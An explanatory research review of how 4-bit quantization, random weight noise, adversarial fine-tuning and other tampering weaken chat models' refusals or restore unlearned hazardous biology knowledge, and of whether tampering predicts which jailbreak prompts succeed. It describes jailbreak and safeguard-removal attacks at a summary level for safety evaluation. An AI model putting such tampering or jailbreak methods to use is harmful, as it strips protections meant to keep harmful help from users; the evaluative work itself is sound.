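Safety training makes a chat model refuse harmful requests, and recent studies disagree about how quantization affects these refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text-quality scores stayed about the same or rose. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample data to choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for personal computers, changed no model's refusal rate by more than 3 points.

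The most recent of these studies, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), found shifts in both directions among three small models. With default 4-bit rounding, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, down from 45.0% at full precision. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that someone else had begun, by 6 points according to an automated judge and 19 according to human labels. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift.

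The two studies got different results even for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that quantizing it with GPTQ or AWQ lowered its refusal rate by 21 to 23 percentage points. Kaya found that GPTQ lowered its compliance rate by 5 points and that AWQ left it about the same. The studies used different prompts and different quantization software, and either could explain the difference.

Kaya also tested whether any weight change as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. He shuffled the rounding errors among neighbouring weights, replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same size, or reversed their signs. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in replies that the automated judge scored as harmful or compliant.

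| Weight change | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or Gaussian, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The direction of the shift thus depended on the pattern of rounding errors and not only on their size. However, there were only six random versions, and they varied a good deal. Two of the shuffled versions of the Llama model lowered compliance by 6 and 7 points.

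Individual answers are much less stable than these averages. At 8 bits, none of Kaya's models changed its overall rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, yet 3% to 10% of prompts got a different label when the start of the reply was supplied. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a simple account of such changes in reward models, which score the answers of other models. If rounding adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the margin m between two options, the probability that the choice changes is

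P(change) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% when the margin equals σ and 2% when it is twice as large. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed choices had margins below 2σ.

Noise of this kind changes close decisions in both directions, so the overall rate can stay the same. Only a more systematic effect shifts the rate. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found one in a small decision model, where rounding lowered all the margins by a similar amount, which ranged from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. Earlier work on 16 language models had instead found that quantization shrinks margins towards zero.

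An ordinary quality check can miss such a shift. When Kaya applied only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as before, but the share of prompts it complied with had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

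## Random noise in the weights of language models

A chat model can keep refusing harmful requests after random noise has changed all its weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the region of weights where the model still refuses the "safety basin", and they found that refusals fail abruptly at its edge. Rounding a model's weights to a given number format produces only one set of errors, but a tester can choose the size of random noise and sample it many times. These samples show how far the weights can move in a typical direction before the model fails, but not in the worst one.

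### Refusals in four chat models

Peng and colleagues tested the chat versions of four open models with seven or eight billion weights: LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, version 0.2 of Mistral-7B and version 1.5 of Vicuna-7B. They drew a random direction d from a Gaussian distribution and scaled it, layer by layer, to the length of the layer's own weights wᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖.

The length ‖wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The model was then tested with noise α × d̂ added to its weights w, for a range of positive and negative α. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights, so α is a relative scale, like the one used for AlexNet.

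At each step, the model answered the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The attack success rate stayed close to its original low level for small α in either direction, then rose abruptly. All four models had this low region, or basin, but its width and depth varied. The shape was similar when a safety classifier judged the answers instead of the phrase list, and when the requests came from another test set. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

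A model can stop refusing while it still writes fluently. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2-7B solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and also answered a harmful request that it normally refuses. At α = +0.25, it refused the harmful request but called the arithmetic problem unclear. When α was beyond about 0.4 in either direction, its output was mostly nonsense. Under the phrase list, nonsense counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The outermost part of the "unsafe" region therefore consists of broken models that would provide little useful harmful information.

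### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin under noise:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

They averaged the score over three random directions, after checking on LLaMA2 that three gave nearly the same result as eight. The formula also requires the attack success rate to be below 100. Read literally, this excludes every point where the model has failed completely, although they describe averaging over all sampled models.

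The difference matters, as two invented models show. The table gives their attack success rates in percent.

| α | 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 | ±0.3 | ±0.4 | ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Model A has a margin of 90 at seven of the eleven points and 0 at the other four, so its average is 7 × 90 / 11 = 57.3. Model B has a margin of 100 at three points and 0 at the other eight, so its average is 3 × 100 / 11 = 27.3. A scores higher on this measure because its basin is wider. Leaving out the complete failures raises the averages to 90 for A and 100 for B, so B scores higher because its basin is deeper.

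The published scores seem to fit the second reading. LLaMA2-7B scored 85.3, although its output was nonsense over about a fifth of the range. If nearly all of that nonsense had counted as successful attacks, a plain average could not have been much above 80. If the second reading is right, VISAGE mainly measures how reliably a model refuses inside its basin and reveals little about the basin's width.

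The VISAGE score separates models that have similar attack success rates without noise. Across all 520 AdvBench requests, the four unperturbed models had attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5%, but their scores ranged from 77.4 for Vicuna to 90.4 for LLaMA3. Small gaps between scores mean little, however, because Peng and colleagues also give Vicuna a score of 73.3 elsewhere, and that 4.1-point difference is larger than the gap between LLaMA2 and Mistral.

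The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, can change the score far more. Removing it lowered the score of an earlier Mistral model, version 0.1, from 74.1 to 20.8. LLaMA3's score of 90.4 was measured with LLaMA2's system prompt. Without any system prompt, the two models scored almost the same, at 81.1 and 80.7. A model's tolerance to weight noise therefore depends partly on the text it receives. For one Vicuna model without a system prompt, some versions with a little noise added to their weights refused more often than the original.

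Later papers have changed how the VISAGE score is computed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 directions and sets the range of α separately for each model, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Adversarial prompts after a small weight change

Ordinary harmful requests fail throughout the basin, but prompts written to defeat a model's refusals can succeed on the original weights. Peng and colleagues found that many such prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, stopped working after small random changes to the weights. Some noisy versions of LLaMA2 and Vicuna were much safer against these prompts than the originals.

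The likely reason is that the adversarial prompts were fitted to one exact set of weights. The model usually refuses an ordinary harmful request by a wide margin, so a little noise makes no difference. A search for an adversarial prompt can stop as soon as the model complies, so the prompt it finds may only barely work. Even a small shift in the model's scores can then make it refuse again.

The evidence for LLaMA2 is limited. JailbreakBench had only six prompts that were supposed to work on it, and only four of them did in this test. The starting success rate is therefore 66.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 96%, and each prompt that starts or stops working changes the rate by 16.7 percentage points.

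Another problem is that the collection included these prompts because they worked on the original weights, which left more room for noise to break them than to help them. The result shows that old prompts transfer poorly to noisy weights, but not that the noisy model is harder to attack with new ones. Peng and colleagues mention adding noise before each answer as a simple defence, and point out that attackers could respond by searching for prompts that work on several noisy versions at once.

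### Random and worst-case directions of equal length

Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2025) extended the test from refusals to other abilities. They used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and measured general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusals (AdvBench). They added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight, without scaling it to the size of the weights.

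Every ability had a basin, but the widths differed. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for programming was narrower than the one for general knowledge, and in Mistral, the basin for refusals was narrower. Among six Qwen2.5 models, larger models had wider basins. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had almost no basin, while the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Three models that also process images had similar basins.

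Chen and colleagues then used gradients to search for the most damaging perturbation of the same length as the random noise. Every ability they measured collapsed at the smallest size they tried.

This is unsurprising given the arithmetic for a single unit. Noise with standard deviation σ in n weights has a length of about σ × √n. Chen and colleagues give a length of 251 for σ = 0.003 in Qwen2.5-7B, which corresponds to about 7 billion weights. If the model's output were a linear function of its weights, a change in the worst direction would have about √n, or 84,000, times the effect of a typical random change of the same length. A step that is small for random noise is therefore very large for a change in a chosen direction. All the curves were already at their worst at the first step, so the worst-case basin is narrower than that step, but the experiment did not measure how much narrower.

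A theorem gives a lower limit for a slightly different system, one that adds fresh noise to its weights before answering. If such a system has an average safety score of p, then after any further weight change of length r its average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this guarantee falls to 0.5 when r is 0.0038. The random noise itself is about 65,000 times as long. The bound may be very loose, but it shows how little a wide random basin can promise about chosen changes.

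Training with noise in the weights can widen a model's basin. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model of 127 million weights, adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. When they tested it with noise of σ = 0.035, its loss rose only from 3.11 to 3.52, while the loss of an ordinarily trained version rose from 3.05 to 7.41. The loss of a version trained with SAM rose from 3.08 to 5.01. This order matches the results for image classifiers, where training with random noise also worked best against large random noise.

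### What the 99% confidence claim covers

Chen and colleagues state with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. At 0.02, the figure is more than 65%. These are statistical bounds, since no one can test every direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions.

Estimating the share of random directions that leave the score unchanged is like estimating the share of red balls in a very large urn. Each direction is one draw, and the number of dimensions doesn't affect the calculation. Suppose we draw 51 directions and all of them leave the score unchanged. If the true share were 90% or less, the probability of this would be at most 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.46%. A two-sided 99% interval allows 0.5% on each side, so its lower bound is above 90%. The Clopper–Pearson formula, which Chen and colleagues used, extends this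 reasoning to samples in which some directions change the score.

The claim applies only to directions drawn at random, but an attacker would choose them deliberately. The gradient search showed that the most damaging directions can exist even if they make up a negligible share of the total. The claim also covers only one model, one set of requests and one way of judging the answers.

A model's answers can change even when its score doesn't. Chen and colleagues gave one harmful request to the original model and nine noisy versions. They always used the most probable next token, so only the weight noise could change the output. The wording varied, but all ten answers were refusals.

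The stated noise level of 0.01 is also doubtful. In the detailed results for the same model, the safety score was constant only up to 0.001, and the programming score had fallen to zero by 0.006. According to its description, the confidence test sampled noise only up to 0.003. The 0.01 can hardly be on the same scale as these figures. There is good evidence that a basin exists, but its width in Qwen2.5-7B remains uncertain by a factor of several.

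The basin is not equally wide in every direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that refusals survived large changes along the line from a model's unaligned weights to its aligned ones, but failed quickly when the weights moved in the direction produced by training on harmful examples. They attribute the danger to directions at right angles to the alignment line. That can't be the full explanation, because in billions of dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to that line, and Peng and colleagues found random directions harmless inside the basin. The harmful direction is probably dangerous because it comes from training that specifically weakens refusals.

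### From fragile embeddings to fragile inputs

Chen and colleagues also argue that if small weight changes can break a model, small input changes can too. The earlier single-layer calculation went in the opposite direction, from an input change to a weight change with the same effect. Chen and colleagues' argument needs an extra condition and applies only to the first layer, the embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

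Write a token as a vector x with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token in question and 0 for the rest. The embedding matrix W has one column per token, so Wx picks out that token's column. A weight change δ_W and an input change δₓ give

(W + δ_W)x = Wx + δ_W x and W(x + δₓ) = Wx + Wδₓ.

They have the same effect if

Wδₓ = δ_W x.

Zhang and colleagues used the same comparison in their study of SAM and adversarial training. A suitable δₓ exists for every possible δ_W only if W can produce every vector with as many entries as the embedding, so W must have full row rank. (Chen and colleagues write "column full-rank", but in this notation the condition applies to the rows.) The condition is plausible for a language model, which usually has many more tokens than numbers per embedding.

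A change to the input can have the same effect as a change to the embedding weights. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which form the columns of W, and the input is the first token, x = (1, 0, 0). A weight change moves that token's embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). With the original weights, the input (1, 0.1, 0) also produces (1, 0.1), because it adds a tenth of the second token's embedding. If the second number were 0 in all three embeddings, W would not have full row rank, and no input could produce (1, 0.1).

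The example also shows the main weakness of the argument. The input (1, 0.1, 0) is one token plus a tenth of another, but a user can only type whole tokens, so the first two entries can only be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Someone who runs a copy of the model could feed in the altered embedding directly, but a customer of an online service normally can't.

Even if inputs could vary continuously, the argument would have two more gaps. Full row rank guarantees that some input change matches a small weight change, but that input change could be very large if the embeddings hardly vary in the direction needed. The argument also starts from fragile embedding weights, whereas the worst-case search could change the weights of the whole model. The search might succeed only because of changes to later layers, and there may be no input change with the same effect.

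The reverse argument gives a narrow guarantee for real tokens. Replacing one token with another has the same effect as changing the first token's embedding into the second's, so the theorem for weight changes applies, again to a system that adds noise before answering. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, it guarantees an average safety score above 0.5 only if the two embeddings are less than 0.0038 apart. Chen and colleagues say that some pairs are close together, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but that only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect. They describe the analysis as heuristic and exclude attacks that change how the text splits into tokens. The analysis therefore explains little about adversarial prompts, which can differ from ordinary ones in many tokens.

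### Gradual decline or a basin

Peng and colleagues contrast the safety basin with capability, which they say declines gradually as noise grows. Chen and colleagues found basins for capability too, and they attribute the disagreement to the metric. They say the earlier study used likelihood, the probability a model gives to the right answer, while they checked whether the model's written answer was correct.

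Suppose a question has two possible answers, and noise gradually lowers the probability of the right one from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The loss, −ln p, rises from 0.11 to 0.22, 0.36, 0.51 and 0.92. But if the model always gives the more probable answer, it is right the first four times and wrong the last, so its accuracy stays flat and then drops. Chen and colleagues found a smooth curve for likelihood in Qwen2.5-7B and a basin for written answers, which is good evidence that the shape of the curve depends on the metric.

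It is probably not the only cause. MMLU, which both studies used, is a multiple-choice test usually scored by the share of questions on which the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so its score also counts each answer as right or wrong. Scores on written answers can also decline gradually, as Qwen2.5-7B's did in programming.

| Noise (σ) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
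|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (%) | 88 | 89 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 45 | 0 |

The score is flat at first, but it loses 12 points between 0.002 and 0.004, before the steep fall.

The choice of models could also matter. Peng and colleagues measured capability only on LLaMA2-7B, along one random direction and in three MMLU subjects, two of which have 100 questions each. The model's score in abstract algebra had a second peak at α = 0.2, and its score in US foreign policy was slightly higher at 0.15 than without noise. Such small bumps could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues used newer models, and their smallest Qwen had no clear basin even when they counted written answers, so the metric alone doesn't create one. Neither study ran the other's models with its own metric, which would have separated the effect of the metric from that of the models.

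Results can still be compared across the different noise scales. In a layer whose weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, for example, α = 0.25 on Peng and colleagues' scale is σ = 0.005 on Chen and colleagues'. However, absolute noise disrupts layers with small weights more, and this could change which ability fails first.

Refusals can also become less frequent gradually. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added absolute Gaussian noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. They don't explain the unit of their noise levels, which can't be on the raw scale of the weights. The table shows unsafe answers as measured with a trained classifier and, separately, with a list of refusal phrases.

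| Weight change | Perplexity | Accuracy on other tasks (%) | Unsafe, classifier (%) | Unsafe, phrase list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| Noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 21.7 |
| Noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3 | 21.0 | 22.8 |

Unsafe answers increased at every step, without a flat region or a sudden jump. These noise levels may all lie inside the basin, since most requests still failed to get an unsafe answer. But the model already answered a tenth of the requests without noise, so it was probably close to answering some others, and noise could make it answer a few more at a time. The AdvBench requests may produce a sharper edge because the original models firmly refuse nearly all of them.

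The difference between the two measures of safety also grew, from 2.6 points without noise to 11.6 at the highest noise level. As noise increased, the phrase list probably counted a growing number of confused answers as unsafe, as it does with nonsense. A steep drop in safety measured with a phrase list alone may therefore exaggerate how much harmful help a noisy model gives.

Random noise approximated quantization poorly in this test. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity less than the weakest noise did, but the classifier flagged more unsafe answers after rounding than after the strongest noise. This agrees with Kaya's finding that the pattern of the rounding errors matters as well as their size.

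Scores are not strictly constant even deep inside a basin. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) drew 1,000 random perturbations with σ = 0.001 for each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Some perturbations raised accuracy on a reasoning task and others lowered it, with a larger share helping in larger models. The perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Part of the gain came from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) links such improvements to the width of the region of weights that produces a given behaviour. Random search found improvements in 17% of the widest quarter of regions and in none of the narrowest quarter.

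Chen and colleagues plotted only one random direction per model because different directions gave nearly identical curves. Gan and Isola's results suggest that the curves share an overall shape, while individual perturbations still raise or lower a score. An average score that stays flat across many random perturbations can therefore hide changes that matter for a particular task, and a test with only one random perturbation can miss them.

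## Whether weight changes predict which prompts will succeed

Random noise rarely produces the most damaging weight changes, but fine-tuning can find them because it moves the weights towards a chosen result. Che and colleagues used fine-tuning and other deliberate changes to test whether tampering with a model might reveal how vulnerable it is to prompts that nobody has found yet. In their experiments, tampering usually didn't underestimate how much a set of prompt attacks could achieve, but it often gave far too high an estimate and couldn't identify which prompts would work.

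### The limits of testing with prompts

A tester who finds no successful prompt has shown only that the prompts they tried failed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, used a fixed set of attack prompts for Llama-2-7B and changed only the system prompt. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described an ordinary personality trait. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of five such system prompts gave a higher success rate than the default setting.

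Che and colleagues draw an analogy with engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect, and a test that lets an attacker change a model's internals might similarly cover prompts that nobody foresaw. Developers seldom report such tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before its release.

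### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

Of the five input attacks, two searched for prompts using gradients, one searched using perplexity, one used prompts written by a person, and one used prompts written by another model. Two of the six tampering attacks changed the model's activations. The other four changed its weights, through pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so a prompt that forced the right letter for one question would not count as recovering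 knowledge.

The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version from each method.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
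| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

The unlearning score rewards a method for removing the hazardous knowledge and penalizes it for damaging everything else:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (largest possible fall in biology accuracy).

For RR, biology accuracy fell by 44 of a possible 45 points and general ability fell by about 1, so the score is (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. TAR resisted tampering best but scored only 0.09. Its general ability fell by about 38 points, and it often struggled to write fluently. In most of their comparisons, Che and colleagues counted higher-scoring models more heavily, so that a model too damaged to answer anything would have little influence.

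### What the three components show

Each version can be described by eleven numbers, the points of accuracy it regained under each attack. Principal component analysis finds combinations of these numbers, called components, that capture most of the variation between versions. If the numbers always rose and fell together, one component would account for all the variation. If they were unrelated and varied equally, three components out of eleven would account for about 27%. Che and colleagues found that three accounted for 89%, and concluded that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

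The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gains varied much more for some attacks than for others. In the table, the gains from the best tampering attack range from 8 to 47 points for every model except the original, while those from the best input attack range from 1 to 14. Che and colleagues describe centring the numbers but not rescaling them, so the attacks whose gains varied most would dominate the result. Suppose the gains from two fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 10 points and those from the other nine attacks 2 points. The total variance would be 2 × 100 + 9 × 4 = 236. Three components would account for 204 of this, or 86%, even if no two attacks were correlated.

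Correlations are better evidence because they don't depend on how much each attack varies. Correlations among the input attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so a version that was vulnerable to one kind of prompt was usually vulnerable to the others. The tampering attacks were less closely correlated with the input attacks and with one another.

### Why harmless changes are informative

Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were among the tampering attacks whose results tracked those of the input attacks, even though neither is aimed at the hazardous knowledge. Their results were closest to those of the input attacks that don't use gradients.

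The likely reason is that neither change can teach the model any biology. Pruning only removes weights, and the harmless text was about other subjects. If accuracy on the biology questions rises anyway, the model must still have had the knowledge, and the suppression must have been weak enough for an unrelated change to disturb. A prompt can't add knowledge to the weights either, so it too should work best where the suppression is weak. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, likewise treats quantization and training on unrelated data as changes that cannot restore forgotten knowledge.

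Adversarial fine-tuning is less useful for predicting which versions a prompt could also defeat, because it succeeds on nearly all of them, whether the suppression is weak or strong. For example, tampering brought both ELM and RR back to roughly the original accuracy, but the best input attack gained 14 points on ELM and only 2 on RR.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on the same base model and found a different pattern. They distinguished relearning, which trains the model on the suppressed subject again, from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Resistance to adversarial prompts was more closely related to resistance to relearning than to resistance to the other fine-tuning. They suggest that relearning and adversarial prompts are both worst-case tests aimed at the suppressed subject.

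The two results may be compatible. Fan and colleagues used a single gradient-guided input attack, while the harmless weight changes in the other study most resembled attacks that don't use gradients. The disagreement could also be partly chance, since one study had only twelve models and the other had 65 closely related ones. It will remain unclear which weight change better predicts which prompts will succeed until someone runs both sets of attacks on the same models.

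The choice of weight change can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. Fan and colleagues repeated part of their test on Qwen2.5-14B with NPO and RMU. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, the NPO version regained far more of the knowledge, scoring 0.53 to 0.70 against 0.32 to 0.36 for RMU. After relearning, the RMU version regained more, scoring 0.79 against 0.69 for NPO.

Fan and colleagues also object to measuring knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, which is how Che and colleagues measured it. On one question, the NPO and RMU versions of Llama both picked the same wrong letter, which looks like successful forgetting. When asked to answer in words, both produced nonsense. A low score may therefore mean that a model has lost the ability to answer rather than the knowledge.

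### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

For each version, Che and colleagues compared the better result from the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks with the best result from the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 versions. They repeated the comparison with attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had developed and that the researchers who built the defences could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

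There are good reasons to expect this. Fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the network by tiny amounts and follow the gradient at each step, whereas an input attack must choose among whole tokens. The earlier calculation for a single layer also showed that a weight change can reproduce the effect of any input change, but the reverse is not always true. That calculation required a different weight change for each input. Here, each prompt attack had to work for every question, so the two kinds of attack are easier to compare.

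The 64 out of 65 figure also doesn't cover attackers who fit a new prompt to each question. They might recover more than any universal prompt would.

A cautious estimate isn't necessarily useful. A tester could have made a safe estimate for all eight unlearned versions in the table without any tampering, by assuming that prompts can bring back everything the original model knew. That assumption predicts an accuracy of 70%, well above the 39% that the best input attack reached on any of them. For RR, tampering gives an estimate of 66%, only slightly below 70%, while the best input attack reached 28%. The tampering estimate is clearly below 70% only for RMU and TAR.

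The overestimate matters less for a model with published weights. Anyone can fine-tune such a model, so the 66% directly measures what a tamperer could recover. For a model that users can reach only through prompts, that figure may greatly exaggerate the risk.

The estimate can also be too low. On the original model, which had no suppression to undo, the best input attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. In a smaller experiment on refusals, the estimate was too low for only one of nine models, a version trained to comply with every request. Fine-tuning seems to give a cautious estimate because it removes a safeguard efficiently, so there is little reason to expect a cautious estimate for a model without a safeguard.

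### Fine-tuning compared with random noise

Fine-tuning can succeed where random weight changes of similar size fail. It computes which way each weight should move to make the desired answers more likely, so the effects of its small changes add up, whereas the effects of random changes inside a safety basin mostly cancel.

Harmless fine-tuning lies between the two. It changes the weights for an unrelated goal and disturbs a safeguard only as a side effect. The changes made in pruning are also chosen, usually to do as little damage as possible. Rounding has no goal. It can undo unlearning, but in Fan and colleagues' test, 4-bit rounding restored none of the hazardous biology knowledge removed by either of the two unlearning methods they tried.

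None of the eleven attacks used random noise, so the study provides no evidence that the width of a safety basin, or a score such as VISAGE, predicts how a model will respond to adversarial prompts.

### How much tampering results improve a prediction

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results add useful information to results from prompts. They used linear regression to predict how much unlearned knowledge the most successful input attack would recover from a model version, given the results of a few other attacks. To simulate facing a model trained by an unknown method, they fitted the regression to versions from all but one unlearning method and tested it on versions from the remaining method.

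With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks to be among them raised the quality of the prediction from r = 0.77 to 0.83. The appendix gives the improvement as 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. If 0.77 and 0.83 are correlations, they correspond to R² values of 0.59 and 0.69, a gain of about 0.1. If they are already R² values, the gain is 0.06. Either way, the improvement is modest and fits the stated range.

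Part of the improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from, because Che and colleagues reported the best set of predictors in each case. Six input attacks, counting the UK institute's, can form 15 sets of four, and adding six tampering attacks raises that number to 495. The larger collection includes the original 15, so its best result can't be worse, and with so many candidates some will do well by luck. A fairer test would choose the set on some versions and measure its accuracy on others.

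Che and colleagues think their figure more likely understates the benefit than overstates it. The two strongest input attacks worked in similar ways, and their results had a correlation of 0.88, so the results of each already predicted those of the other well. Tampering results could add more when predicting a new kind of prompt attack that is less like the known ones. This is plausible, but the UK institute's attacks, the closest example in the study, had results that correlated less well with tampering. Tampering results also did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack, as opposed to the worst one.

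The predictions didn't carry over well to the UK institute's own test of biological capabilities. Scores on that test had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on WMDP-Bio. After Che and colleagues controlled for this correlation, the gains from tampering explained little of the remaining variation in scores, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning again explained more than the other kinds of tampering.

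### One base model and nine refusal models

All 65 versions came from the same original model, and most were successive stages of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points are not independent and treat their p-values only as a rough guide. If the versions were independent, 64 successes out of 65 would put the true success rate above about 92% with 95% confidence. If only the eight methods count as independent, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true rate as low as 63%.

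Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models were vulnerable to more similar prompts when they came from the same pretraining run. They took 75 small language models, each from its own pretraining run, and gave each the same safety training twice with the examples in a different order. They then recorded how often each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts got past each resulting model's refusals. These success rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, and 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data.

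The ranking of attacks was even less stable. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Chang and colleagues studied refusals in models with one billion weights, and unlearning methods differ more from one another than two orderings of the same examples do. Still, a relationship between attacks that holds across versions of one Llama model may be partly due to that model's pretraining.

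Their study also separates how often a model fails from which prompts make it fail. Che and colleagues measured only how often, since they recorded one overall gain in accuracy for each attack. Even if the results of tampering and prompt attacks correlated perfectly, a developer could predict only how much knowledge a prompt attack could recover, not which prompts to block.

The experiment on refusals used nine models, all fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct or identical to it. Fine-tuning again matched or beat the best standard input attack on eight of them, but there was no clear correlation between tampering and those attacks. With nine independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but nine points can differ in at most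 eight independent directions, which makes a high figure easier to reach.

The success of tampering attacks correlated with that of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. However, Cascade was generally more successful than the tampering attacks, which used a single turn. An upper estimate based on fine-tuning would therefore have been too low for Cascade, even though the estimate is supposed to cover unfamiliar, stronger attacks of this kind.

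### Tampering with 21 open-weight models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards in other model families fail under tampering. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Eight were kinds of fine-tuning, two of them harmless in intent, and the ninth altered internal activations. An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

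They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge. Without this limit, the search can pick a model that complies with every request but has lost too much general knowledge to give useful answers. One tampered Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Deliberately harmful tampering was far more effective than harmless fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful tampering scored 0.85 on average and harmless fine-tuning scored 0.35. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones. The smallest models seemed more resistant, mostly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing. Under harmful tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although the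 two models refused about equally often.

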